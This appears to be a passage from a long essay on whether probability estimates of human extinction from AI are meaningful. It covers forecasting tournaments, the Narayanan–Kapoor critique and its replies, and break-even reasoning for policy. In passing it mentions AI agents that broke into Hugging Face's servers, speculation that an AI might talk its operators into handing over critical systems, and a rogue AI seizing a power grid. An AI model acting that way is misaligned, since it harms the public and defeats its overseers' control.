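The best evidence that people's judgment can produce accurate probabilities comes from tournaments that an American intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited volunteers to answer questions such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb before a certain date. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) found that less than an hour of training improved the volunteers' Brier scores by 6% to 11%.

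Each year the project called the top 2% of its forecasters superforecasters. Some of them must have been lucky. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019) uses a simple model to argue that 100 questions are too few to show who is more accurate in the long run. If 100 events each have exactly a 50% chance of happening, a perfect forecaster says 50% every time and scores 0.25. A rival who is always wrong by ten points, in a random direction, has about a one in seven chance of beating her. With 300 such rivals, about 40 would finish ahead of her. Forecasters who had only been lucky would tend to lose their lead in later years, but the superforecasters generally stayed ahead of the other volunteers, so many of them must have had real skill.

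Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, tested whether exact percentages are more informative than broad categories. They sorted 888,328 of the project's forecasts, covering 380 questions, into bins and replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its bin. With two bins, roughly "likely" and "unlikely", the average Brier score got 31% worse, and with three it got 12% worse. With the seven verbal categories that American intelligence agencies recommend, it got only 0.7% worse overall, but 6% worse for superforecasters.

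Vague words can also mislead readers. Friedman and colleagues recall that before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30%. They told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance", and he took this to mean the odds were good.

There is less evidence for rare events. According to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, Friedman noted that precise numbers improved accuracy most on very rare events. This was true of superforecasters. When the team used seven equal bins, rounding superforecasters' answers in the lowest bin (0% to 14%) to its midpoint made their Brier scores 86% worse on average. For forecasters as a whole, the same rounding made the average Brier score 3% worse but slightly improved the median, and under the log rule it improved both the average and the median. Many ordinary forecasters had apparently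 been too sure that unlikely events wouldn't happen.

Neither result shows that anyone can tell 1% from 0.1%. A bin that reaches 14% is too wide to test that distinction, and the team replaced every 0% forecast with 1% before calculating log scores. The volunteers also made their forecasts, on average, only 76 days before the questions closed.

### Forecasts over 10 and 25 years

Old forecasts about the distant future are hard to grade. Many are too vague to judge right or wrong, as Open Philanthropy found, and sometimes the data needed to check them no longer exist. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) uses a rare set of precise forecasts. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked specialists and other well-informed people how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10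 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about changes to borders.

Specialists in nuclear proliferation forecast it more accurately than the other forecasters, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057. When they gave a country more than a 50% chance of acquiring nuclear weapons, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others. Specialists in border disputes had no advantage on their subject, scoring 0.097 against 0.092. On both subjects, the specialists beat a formula that used the true base rate as the probability for every case, though nobody could have known that rate in advance.

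This shows that some forecasts can be accurate 25 years ahead, but Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose things that change slowly. The sample was also small, with 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, which discusses the same results, suggests that most of the questions were easy, the forecasters were unusually gifted, or probably some of both.

For rare catastrophes, the answer scale was a bigger problem. It went up in steps of ten percentage points, and Tetlock told people to round down to zero if they thought the chance was closer to zero than to 10%. As a result, 65% of answers were zero. A forecaster who believed the chance was 4% and one who believed it was one in a million gave the same answer and got the same score.

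The 1997 group also estimated the chance that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat. The proliferation specialists gave an average of 5% for the next 10 years and 11% for the next 25, while the others gave 13% and 18%. Nobody used one, so the specialists scored better. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that a nuclear war by 2007 would have reversed the ranking, giving the specialists an average log score of 3.21 on these questions, worse than the others' 2.63. They recommend the log score for catastrophes because it penalizes people who dismissed something that then happened.

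In 2005, US Senator Richard Lugar asked about 80 security specialists for the chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years. Their answers averaged 29%. The decade passed without an attack, but that is only weak evidence that their estimate was too high. A decade without an attack had a 99% chance under a forecast of 1% and a 71% chance under a forecast of 29%, so it favours the lower forecast by only about 1.4 to 1. It would take about nine such decades to reach odds of 20 to 1.

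### The tournament questions that have resolved

Experts and superforecasters did about equally well on the 38 of the 172 XPT questions that had resolved by mid-2025, but they made different mistakes. Both groups underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters more so. The figures below, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, are the probabilities each group gave to the actual outcomes.

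| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These four tests aren't independent, because the same rapid improvement in language models lies behind all of them. Someone who misjudged that improvement would get all four wrong, so the evidence is closer to a single test that favours the experts by between 2 and 4 to 1. Multiplying the ratios between the columns gives about 65 to 1, but that would be right only if the tests were independent. The tests also concern only how fast AI would improve, and a person can be wrong about that and still be right that people will keep AI under control.

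The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters on climate technology. Their median forecast for the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024 was $3.50 a kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year. The experts had expected 600,000 tonnes and the superforecasters 320,000.

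Both groups easily beat members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. This was partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or things that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, but even the median didn't beat the rule that extended the trend.

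These results matter because people rely on the tournament's forecasts for events that nobody can check. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), for instance, treats them as the gold standard for estimating the risk of biological catastrophes. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlations between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of the various long-term risks were all close to zero. Accuracy on those questions therefore gives no reason to favor high or low estimates of extinction risk.

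One explanation is that skill at forecasting test scores and hydrogen prices has little to do with skill at forecasting extinction. Another is that 38 questions measure skill too roughly to reveal a real connection. The data can't distinguish between these explanations. In either case, the record so far gives no reason to prefer the experts' estimate of a 3% chance of extinction from AI to the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%, or the reverse.

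More of the questions will resolve in 2030, including one on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and experts gave it 9%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends running frequent tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away, to find out which kinds of forecaster are most accurate. It acknowledges that nobody has worked out how to extend these methods to questions about the distant future.

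### The forecaster who never goes below 1%

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that asking forecasters more questions would help. In a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they use a thought experiment to argue that a forecaster could greatly exaggerate every rare danger without this showing in her track record.

Suppose forecasters F and G both know the true probability of every event. F reports it exactly, but G never goes below 1%, so she reports 1% for an event with a one in a million chance. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and F and G answer different sets of questions. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, each would have to make on the order of a hundred million forecasts for F to have a 95% chance of getting the better log score, and on the order of a trillion with the Brier score.

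They derive these figures as follows, writing ε for G's floor of 1%.

1. Only a fraction ε of events have a true probability below ε, so G's floor changes her forecast on just one question in 100.
2. On those questions, F's expected advantage is tiny. It is proportional to ε for the log score and to ε² for the Brier score. Averaged over all questions, it is proportional to ε² and ε³.
3. Each forecaster's score on a question also varies by luck, with a variance of about 0.1. Over *N* questions, luck therefore moves the average score by about √(0.1/*N*).
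4. For F's advantage to stand out, it has to be much larger than this. *N* must then be on the order of 1/ε⁴ for the log score, or a hundred million, and 1/ε⁶ for the Brier score, or a trillion.

These figures are order-of-magnitude estimates, and the derivation is sound given its assumptions. Including the omitted constants gives about two billion and two trillion.

But the result depends heavily on F and G answering different questions. Nearly all the luck in step 3 comes from ordinary events. For example, F might give a 60% chance to a candidate who then loses, while G might get easier questions that week. If both forecasters answer the same questions, their forecasts are identical on 99% of them, so the luck on those cancels out exactly, and only the questions with a true probability below 1% can separate the two.

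The table redoes the calculation on that basis. Narayanan and Kapoor did not do this recalculation. For F to have a 95% chance of winning, *N* must be about 2.7 times the variance of the difference between the two scores, divided by the square of F's average advantage. The 2.7 is the square of 1.645, because 95% of a bell curve lies below the point 1.645 standard deviations above its mean.

| Same questions for both | Log score | Brier score |
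|---|---|---|
| F's average advantage per question | ε²/4 = 0.000025 | ε³/3 = 0.00000033 |
| Variance of the difference per question | ε²/4 = 0.000025 | ε⁴/3 = 0.0000000033 |
| Questions needed | 10.8/ε² = 108,000 | 8.1/ε² = 81,000 |
| Questions with a true probability below 1% | about 1,080 | about 810 |

Both totals fall to roughly 100,000, and about 99% of those questions don't help detect G's exaggeration. A tournament that asked only about events with true probabilities below 1% would need around 1,000 questions. About five of the events would happen, whereas G's forecasts imply ten. That is more than two and a half times as many questions as the Good Judgment Project's 380 in the data that Friedman and colleagues used, but organisers could manage it. So Narayanan and Kapoor go too far when they call this kind of exaggeration "simply empirically undetectable".

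Detecting larger exaggerations takes even fewer questions. If someone forecasts 300 comparable events at 1% each and none happens, the result counts against the forecasts, because the chance of seeing no events if 1% were right is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. This check requires neither a scoring rule nor a perfect rival forecaster. The events must be reasonably independent, since 300 events tied to a single crisis could all fail to happen for the same reason.

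For other probabilities, the same test needs a number of cases equal to about three divided by the forecast. Testing the XPT experts' median forecast of 3% for extinction from AI would take about 100 comparable cases without an extinction, and testing the superforecasters' 0.38% would take about 800. No such cases exist, because there is only one human species and nobody has yet built the systems that people fear.

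Readers could test a forecaster on other rare events, such as coups in stable countries or failures of large dams. If she gave 300 of those a 1% chance and none happened, readers would have some reason to lower her other 1% forecasts. But she could reply that AI is unlike dams, and no result from the dams could prove her wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor also raise this reference class problem, and the recalculation doesn't remove it.

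They also suspect that the log score encourages high estimates. Because it penalizes a forecaster so severely for dismissing something that happens, they think that anyone with only a rough idea of the risk will report the upper end of her range. But a proper scoring rule rewards her for reporting the mean of her range, as they acknowledge in a footnote, though they think the median may be closer to what she really believes. If she thinks the chance is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01%, she gets the best expected score by reporting about 0.5%. When a range covers several orders of magnitude, the mean lies near the top of it. Bates and his critics disagreed over the same choice of average, and it doesn't show that the log score makes people exaggerate.

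### Rewarding forecasters for predicting one another

For its questions about 2100, the XPT used reciprocal scoring, which rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts. The idea is that a forecaster who can't find out the others' answers will predict them best by studying the evidence, as other careful people would. She therefore has a reason to study the question properly even though nobody will ever grade her answer against the truth.

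Researchers have tested reciprocal scoring on questions whose answers could be checked, including the effects of Covid-19 policies. Narayanan and Kapoor report that it produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring. They accept that result, but point out that the method assumes that more effort brings forecasters closer to the truth and that forecasters have no easier way to predict each other's forecasts.

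The first assumption is reasonable for the effects of a Covid policy, because a forecaster who spends another day on the question can look up infection rates and compare places that acted at different times. A forecaster who spends another day on extinction from AI will mostly read more arguments, and two months of that barely changed either side's views in the institute's follow-up study.

The XPT has weakened the second assumption. Its medians are now public, so participants in a future tournament can expect others to start from 3% or 0.38% and can score well by staying close to those figures. If many do this, their forecasts will converge even though no one has learned anything about AI, and to an outsider the experts would seem to be starting to agree.

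## The dispute over whether AI risk numbers are made up

Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about track records are part of a wider attack on AI risk estimates. They published *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* in July 2024 and reissued it in autumn 2026, when journalists and politicians were quoting Hubinger's 10%. In a new preface, Narayanan and Kapoor write that the estimates are no more rigorous than two years earlier.

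They object only to governments using forecasts of extinction from AI to make policy, which is a narrower claim than critics and admirers often assume. In their view, these forecasts are extremely unreliable and nobody can justify them. They don't object to academics or companies making them. They think it is generally good to put numbers on forecasts, and Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute on its LEAP panel. They agreed with a 96% forecast on the site Metaculus that AI would match people on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science before 2040, though they thought exams showed little about AI's effects on the world. In the preface, they say they don't accuse forecasters of trying to mislead anyone.

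### Cases, theory and judgment

A forecaster can try to persuade a sceptic with past cases, a theory or her own judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor think all three fail when the risk is extinction from AI.

Past cases are useful to the extent that they resemble the event being forecast. A car insurer's estimates might vary by 20% depending on which past accidents it uses, which is accurate enough for its purposes. Greece's possible exit from the eurozone in 2015 had no exact precedent, but Tetlock has argued that forecasters could treat it as a failed negotiation or as a country leaving an international agreement. For AI, people have suggested comparisons with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

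Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* makes a similar contrast with John Graunt, a London merchant who used parish death records in 1662 to estimate that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before they were six. Anyone could check his sums, but the records gave causes of death and not ages, so Graunt had to guess which of the dead were children. His figure, like AI risk estimates, therefore rested partly on judgment. The difference is that clerks could remove the need to guess by recording ages, as London's began doing in 1728.

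A theory can replace past cases if it describes the situation well enough. In one Conan Doyle story, Sherlock Holmes gives himself a two-thirds chance of catching a suspect because he has worked out that the man is hunting for a jewel hidden in one of six busts of Napoleon. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that physics provides something like this kind of theory for asteroids. Some researchers have estimated the computing power a human-level AI would need by assuming it would match the brain's. Even if that assumption were right, it would not show whether people could control the system.

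Narayanan and Kapoor call the remaining method, judgment, "feelings dressed up as numbers". They read the reasons that XPT forecasters gave and found the kind of speculation anyone might offer, such as that AI might talk its operators into handing over critical systems, or that it might look for resources in space and leave the Earth alone. In their view, judgment still needs past cases or a theory behind it, and relying on it only lets a forecaster avoid explaining herself.

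Dismissing Carlsmith's estimate as made up is unfair, because he explained his reasoning at length. Readers can see why he gave each of his six premises the credence he did, and can reject one without rejecting the others. But his arguments don't show why the third premise should get 40% rather than 25% or 60%, so his choice of exact figures is still largely made up.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that no model can estimate the chance that the model itself is wrong, so anyone who allows for that possibility is guessing. This is true of asteroid estimates too, but the guess matters much less there because several methods of counting impacts give similar answers. AI and asteroid estimates therefore differ in how much they rely on guesswork, and it is hard to say how much guesswork would make an estimate unfit to inform policy.

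### Using words instead

Narayanan and Kapoor want to "cut the charade of quantification". They think experts turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. Their example is Lina Khan, who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission and called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement placed extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war without giving a figure. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer that bluntness, although they strongly disagree with the statement's substance.

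Molly Hickman, who then worked at Metaculus, replied in 2024 that people who avoid numbers still make forecasts, only vaguer ones. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that would help "even if the risk is negligible", and they say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. Hickman asked what range of risks they had in mind and how large the increase would be. She also pointed to an exercise by the CIA analyst Richards Heuer, in which 23 NATO officers attached widely varying probabilities to the same phrases.

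Alexander makes the same case in Astral Codex Ten with an imaginary team of experts on space travel. Its leader might say "very unlikely" about landing on Mars by 2050, reaching Pluto by then, or reaching the Andromeda galaxy, which would take entirely new physics. She could add grades such as "extraordinarily unlikely", but she would have to explain how they differed, and percentages already show the difference. "Unlikely" also covers both a 5% chance and a 25% chance, for which a space agency might make different plans.

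Khan's remark is weaker evidence against using numbers than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. The experts she bewildered knew what a 15% chance was, but were surprised that anyone could feel optimistic about it. If she had said "a small chance", they might never have discovered the disagreement.

Narayanan and Kapoor use a number themselves in their comment on Khan, writing that 15% is about a thousand times higher than what they would be comfortable calling techno-optimist. That puts the techno-optimist level at roughly 0.015%, or one in 6,700. They made the remark in passing, and it concerns a label rather than their estimate of the risk, but it is still more informative than "negligible". For example, it implies that the XPT superforecasters' median of 0.38% for extinction by 2100 is about 25 times too high to count as techno-optimist.

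Other people who decline to give a probability also end up relying on one. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Gowers (2026) says he is far too uncertain to argue for any particular view of the risk. He nevertheless thinks mathematicians should work on AI safety if they can reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, because that would save over eight million lives in expectation. This figure is correct if he means 0.1 percentage points, since a thousandth of 8.3 billion people is 8.3 million. But a risk can only fall by 0.1 percentage points if it is at least 0.1% to begin with, so his calculation assumes that the risk is at least that high.

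### What would change a forecaster's mind

Hickman also argued that numbers show how people would respond to new evidence. In her example, a sceptic puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in a million, and Hickman puts it at 10%. Then someone uses AI in a cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day. The sceptic had given such an attack a 1% chance, and raises her estimate of extinction to one in a thousand. Hickman had given it an 80% chance, so she raises hers only to 10.2%.

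The idea is sound, but the sceptic's numbers contradict one another. If X is extinction and E is the cyberattack, Bayes' theorem says that

P(X | E) = P(E | X) × P(X) / P(E).

P(E | X) is the chance of the attack in a world where AI goes on to kill everyone, and it can't be more than 1. The sceptic's new credence is therefore at most 0.000001/0.01, or one in 10,000, a tenth of the figure in the example. To reach one in a thousand, she would have had to start at one in 100,000 or higher, or give the attack a chance of 0.1% or less. Hickman's own figures are consistent, since the same formula caps her new credence at 12.5%.

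A real sceptic might jump to one in a thousand anyway, but she would be admitting that her reasoning for one in a million was wrong rather than updating on the attack. If she had only ever called the risk "negligible", nobody could have caught the inconsistency, so the error in the example helps Hickman's case a little.

Hickman's best real example is the war in Ukraine. In December 2021, Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. The forecasters' combined estimate was 34% on December 15, 45% on January 28 and 70% on February 11. On February 9, Al Jazeera published an article headed "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". Russia invaded on February 24. Hickman chose this case knowing how it ended, and the forecasters could follow reports of troops gathering at the border. People forecasting extinction from AI have no equally clear sign to watch. Participants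 in the XPT's follow-up study looked for one and found nothing due by 2030 that would settle much of their disagreement.

Narayanan and Kapoor complained that the XPT might produce different numbers if someone repeated it or changed the wording. Hickman answered that forecasts are supposed to change over time. That is a good answer to the first complaint when the world has changed, but Hickman did not reply to the second, and sensitivity to wording would be a defect in any measurement.

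### Does a good record carry over to AI?

Alexander's second argument is based on the record of good forecasters. In his example, Samotsvety, the group that estimated the chance of a nuclear strike on London, gives a 17% chance that a president will be impeached. Alexander lists several properties that make this number better than one picked at random. He proposes calling a number with those properties "the chance of the thing happening". He jokes that anyone with a philosophical objection can call it a "shmrobability", as long as they treat it the same way. He then uses that word for his own estimate, a 20% chance that AI will destroy all humans before 2100.

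The table compares the properties he lists with what is known about estimates of extinction from AI.

| Samotsvety's 17% for impeachment | Estimates of extinction from AI |
|---|---|
| Events that they give 17% happen about 17% of the time | Nobody can check this |
| Markets, experts and other forecasters would independently reach a similar figure | The XPT's two groups had medians of 0.38% and 3% |
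| It rises and falls with the news, by amounts that most people find reasonable | People disagree about which news matters |
| Someone who relied on such numbers at work would do better in the long run | There is no long run of extinctions |

Alexander's 20% fails the second test, and the first and last can't be applied to it. By his own standard, it doesn't qualify for the name he gives the 17%. He accepts that people hold probabilities about AI more lightly than probabilities about impeachment, but says a percentage is still the best way to express a lightly held opinion. That is a reasonable defence of stating the number, but it doesn't give anyone else a reason to adopt it.

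*Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) cites two of Alexander's posts, one putting the chance of extinction from AI at one in five and the other at one in three. Alexander may have changed his mind between them. But he also says that when superforecasters answer 23% rather than 20%, the extra digit carries information, and that would be hard to claim for his own estimates of extinction.

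Alexander also defends people who quote an expert's number in an argument. He compares citing Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who put the chance of a global catastrophe from AI at 20%, to citing climatologists on global warming. Both point to people who know the arguments. The comparison is imperfect because AI researchers don't agree with one another as climatologists do. Answers to the AI Impacts survey varied so widely that someone who wants a different number can easily find another expert to quote.

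Véliz draws a stronger conclusion from this scatter, that forecasters are clueless. The column in The Irish Times compares a 2023 forecast by nine experts, who gave a 30.5% chance that an AI catastrophe would kill most of humanity by 2200, with the superforecasters' 2.1% chance of one that kills at least a tenth by 2100. If the danger were the same every year, 30.5% by 2200 would be about 15% by 2100, which roughly halves the gap. But the nine experts were forecasting a much worse event, so the real disagreement is larger than the adjusted gap.

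Véliz also thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly say that anyone who relies on these estimates at all should use the superforecasters' rather than the AI experts'. They cite past research in which trained forecasters did better than specialists. But the XPT questions that have resolved so far give no reason to prefer either group's estimate of extinction, so the critics' preference for the lower numbers now has less support than it had in 2024.

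### What the public hears

Hubinger's 10% expressed his own degree of belief, but many people probably took it as a measurement. Gold (2026) objects in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that most non-technical people who hear "10%" from Anthropic's head of alignment science will assume it is an expert estimate. Yet nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, and no field has a record of predicting one.

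A writer on LessWrong, a forum whose members have long exchanged such probabilities, concedes much of this. Valentine (2026), in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, points out that most probabilities people meet in ordinary life, such as rain forecasts and the odds of surviving surgery, come from a well-understood procedure. If a financial adviser told a client that her portfolio had a 0.05% chance of going bust, and later admitted that he had guessed, she would be angry even if he had sincerely believed the figure.

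Valentine offers researchers four ways around the problem and isn't enthusiastic about any of them:

- They can explain that there are no good models and then give their number, but people will quote the number without the explanation.
- They can say "a small but serious chance", which loses the estimate.
- They can cite a survey of researchers instead of their own view.
- They can refuse to give a number and say only that the risk is far too high.

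The third option is the worst of these. A survey's margin of error measures how much the result might change with a different sample of researchers, not whether the researchers are right. Quoting it would make the figure look more scientific without improving it. Narayanan and Kapoor criticize this practice in particular and say policymakers should ignore averages from surveys of researchers. They are less critical of the XPT, which published its forecasters' reasons.

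The first option is the most honest, and its drawback is partly the fault of the people who quote the figures. *We're all going to die?*, an essay by a political scientist, accepts p(doom) figures on much the same condition. It classes extinction as uncertainty rather than risk, much as Knight would have, and warns that treating the figures like lottery odds creates an illusion of precision. It still allows their use if everyone understands that they express confidence, which September's headlines make doubtful.

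### Bias and motives

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the estimates are too high as well as unreliable. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and their colleagues then reinforce the belief. Among people who work on AI safety, giving a high p(doom) can show commitment. The forecasting community overlaps with effective altruism, a movement whose members have worried about AI for years. Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasters mostly keep the views they started with, because so little evidence could prove anyone wrong about extinction.

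These pressures are plausible, but nobody has measured how much they raise the estimates, and other pressures could lower them. Someone convinced that AI will kill everyone has a good reason to avoid the industry or, like Coxon, to leave it. People who earn their living by building AI have a reason to think it is safe. In a footnote, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that forecasters might also underestimate the risk. They find the reasons for that less persuasive and leave them out, since people use high estimates to justify restrictions. That is a good reason to examine high estimates first, but it isn't evidence that forecasters mostly overestimate the risk.

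Other critics suspect self-interest. Véliz told The Irish Times that predictions are guesses influenced by people's desires, and that talk of extinction may be partly a marketing strategy for some people. The philosopher Michael LaBossiere argues in *Will AI Kill Us All?* (2026) that established AI companies could use the fear of extinction to obtain regulations that they can afford to follow but new competitors can't.

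AI companies do have a motive to exaggerate the risk, but a low forecast can be just as convenient. Huang, who puts the chance at 0%, sells the chips. Anthropic has also warned investors, whom it had little reason to frighten. The Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) says Reuters and the Financial Times reported that a leaked prospectus for the company's share offering mentioned "existential risks to humanity". Companies routinely list remote dangers in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits, so this is weak evidence of what Anthropic's executives believe, but it seems unlikely that the warning was meant to sell shares. A forecaster's motives are a reason to look for evidence from people with less at stake, but they don't show whether her number is too high.

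### Whether the numbers crowd out other questions

Harford focuses more on what people use the forecasts for than on whether they are right. Some forecasts are small talk, and others are bids for attention. Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster, built a reputation by heavily advertising the forecasts that came true. Harford asks whether the "ritual exchange of P(doom) estimates" is a good way to start serious conversations about AI or to avoid them.

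Josh Marshall, writing for Talking Points Memo, likens putting numbers on AI risk to a late-night conversation in a student dormitory. He describes AI researchers introducing themselves as under-10% or over-10% people, with no framework for assigning such probabilities. He connects this with venture capital, where investors fund ten groups with fantastical plans because one of them might succeed. He calls extinction "a wildly unhelpful prism" for understanding AI, "even if it is a very real risk". He would rather ask what would happen if a rogue AI system took over the electrical grid in the Pacific Northwest and locked everyone else out, because people can picture that and work out how possible it is.

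Marshall is right that a grid failure is easier to analyse, and engineers who study it might learn something about worse failures. But if extinction is a real risk, the difficulty of analysing it isn't a reason to leave it out. His comparison with venture capital also fails, because investors find out within a few years which companies succeeded.

There is only a little evidence on whether the numbers displace other worries. Most respondents to the AI Impacts survey were seriously concerned about false information, and most also saw a real chance of extinction or a comparable loss of power, so people can worry about both. After Hubinger's post, the L.A. Times reported that policymakers from Washington to Sacramento were racing to impose new guardrails. Publishing the number didn't prevent policy discussion, although Coxon's resignation and the break-in at Hugging Face may have done more to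 prompt it.

### The burden of proof

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government that restricts people because of a forecast has to give reasons, unlike someone who predicts the winner of the Kentucky Derby. This matters especially when the rule is a heavy burden and falls more on some people than others. They hold that a liberal democracy should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a ban on releasing AI models openly, which would hurt the people and companies that benefit from those models in order to reduce a speculative future risk.

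Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on anyone who wants restrictions. Some burden of this kind is necessary, because people can imagine disasters much faster than officials can rule them out. As Narayanan and Kapoor note, governments don't worry much about alien invasions. But a government can justify a rule on AI without estimating the probability of extinction. It could point to the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face's servers, whereas there is no comparable evidence about aliens.

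One reader commented under the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary, let alone "likely to increase x-risk", as they write. That last claim is also a forecast about extinction from AI with no reference class, and they promised to defend it in a later essay. The reader was happy with their preference for policies that would help even if the risk is negligible, but asked why those policies shouldn't also have to work if the risk is high.

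The Los Angeles Times column is a clearer case of the same mistake. The columnist quotes Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, who says that forecasts of extinction are "better understood as prophecies" because they all depend on untestable assumptions. The columnist then claims that AI is not poised to extinguish humankind, which also depends on untestable assumptions. Vermeer and his colleagues were more careful in their own study, where they wrote that extinction could not be ruled out, but that anyone trying to cause it would have to overcome significant constraints.

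In *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, Chappell (2026) makes a similar complaint about fellow philosophers. He often can't tell whether those who confidently dismiss AI risk think it is negligible or think people should ignore it even though it isn't. He finds both positions unreasonable. The first needs evidence, just as Hubinger's 10% does, and the second is a claim about how to make decisions.

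The argument from freedom can also be applied to AI companies. Véliz doesn't trust the forecasts, but she points out that the people who carry most of the risk are not the ones making the decisions, and she compares technology executives to bankers in the 2008 financial crisis. A person who reasonably believes that AI might kill her has not agreed to let a company take that risk. If a government must not impose controversial beliefs on people, it is hard to see why a company may impose on everyone else its controversial belief that its product is safe.

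Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* argues that the burden of proof should fall on those who warn of disaster. In 1942, scientists on what became the Manhattan Project worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated that it could not, and the Trinity test went ahead three years later. The article argues that AI forecasters lack this discipline, and that the severity of an outcome is weak evidence of its probability.

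The second point is correct. But the example supports the other side better, because the people building the bomb checked the danger themselves before testing it. Nobody told the worried physicists to prove that the atmosphere would burn. The physicists also had a theory of nuclear reactions good enough to settle the matter, and researchers have no comparable theory of how a superintelligent system would behave. If neither side can prove its case, whoever carries the burden of proof loses by default, so a government that assigns the burden has in effect chosen its policy.

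A probability of extinction also doesn't show how much a given rule would change the risk, which is what a government most needs to know. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay gave the example of an asteroid that people are certain to deflect. The chance of extinction is close to zero, but people still have to deflect the asteroid. Forecasts about AI have the same ambiguity because they include a guess about what people will do to prevent a disaster. A commenter on Hanania's article argued that some optimistic forecasters are probably counting on governments to restrict AI, so nobody should cite their optimism as a reason not to restrict it. Several LEAP forecasters expected protective laws to follow smaller disasters.

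The reader with the asteroid went too far in concluding that probabilities are useless for AI. The reader argued that safety work is part of making a product that does what its users want, so nobody can say what the risk would be without it. But forecasters can estimate the risk with and without a particular rule. Acton similarly wanted officials to estimate the chance of a Russian nuclear attack if Ukraine tried to retake Crimea. Both estimates of AI risk might be badly wrong, but the forecasters would have to explain why the rule makes a difference, and a government could repeat that explanation to the people the rule would burden.

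## Making decisions when no single probability is trusted

To decide whether to pay for a precaution, a government may only need to know whether the disaster is probable enough to justify the cost, not exactly how probable it is.

### The break-even probability

Suppose a disaster would cost *L*, and a measure costing *c* would cut its probability *p* by a fraction *r*. The expected loss is *pL* without the measure and (1 − *r*)*pL* with it, so the measure saves *rpL* on average. It is worth taking if that is more than *c*, which means

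*p* > *c* / (*rL*).

Suppose, using invented figures, that a catastrophe would cause a loss of $10,000 billion and that a $1 billion measure would cut its probability by a tenth. The measure breaks even if the probability of the catastrophe is 1/(0.1 × 10,000), or 0.1%. If credible estimates run from 0.01% to 10%, the decision depends on which estimate the government believes. At 0.01%, the measure would save $0.1 billion on average, and at 10% it would save $100 billion.

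If the same measure costs $50 million, the break-even probability falls to 0.005%, which is below every credible estimate. Officials can then disagree about *p* by a factor of a thousand and still agree that the measure is worth its cost.

However, decision-makers are often no surer of *r*, the fraction by which a measure cuts the risk, than of *p*, the probability of the catastrophe. If the cheap measure cut the risk by only 0.1%, the break-even probability would rise to 0.5%, and the choice would depend on *p* again.

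### Three ways to choose with a range

An official whose evidence supports only a range of probabilities can't calculate a single expected loss. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for choosing what to do in that case.

In *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (1986, journal version 1989), Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed judging each option by its worst expected result across the range of probabilities and choosing the option whose worst result is best. If the government does nothing, its worst expected loss is $1,000 billion, at a probability of 10%. If it takes the $1 billion measure, its worst expected loss is $901 billion. Under this rule, the government should take the measure, and should be willing to pay up to $100 billion for it. A higher probability of disaster makes both options worse, so an official who follows the rule acts like someone who is sure that the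 probability is 10%.

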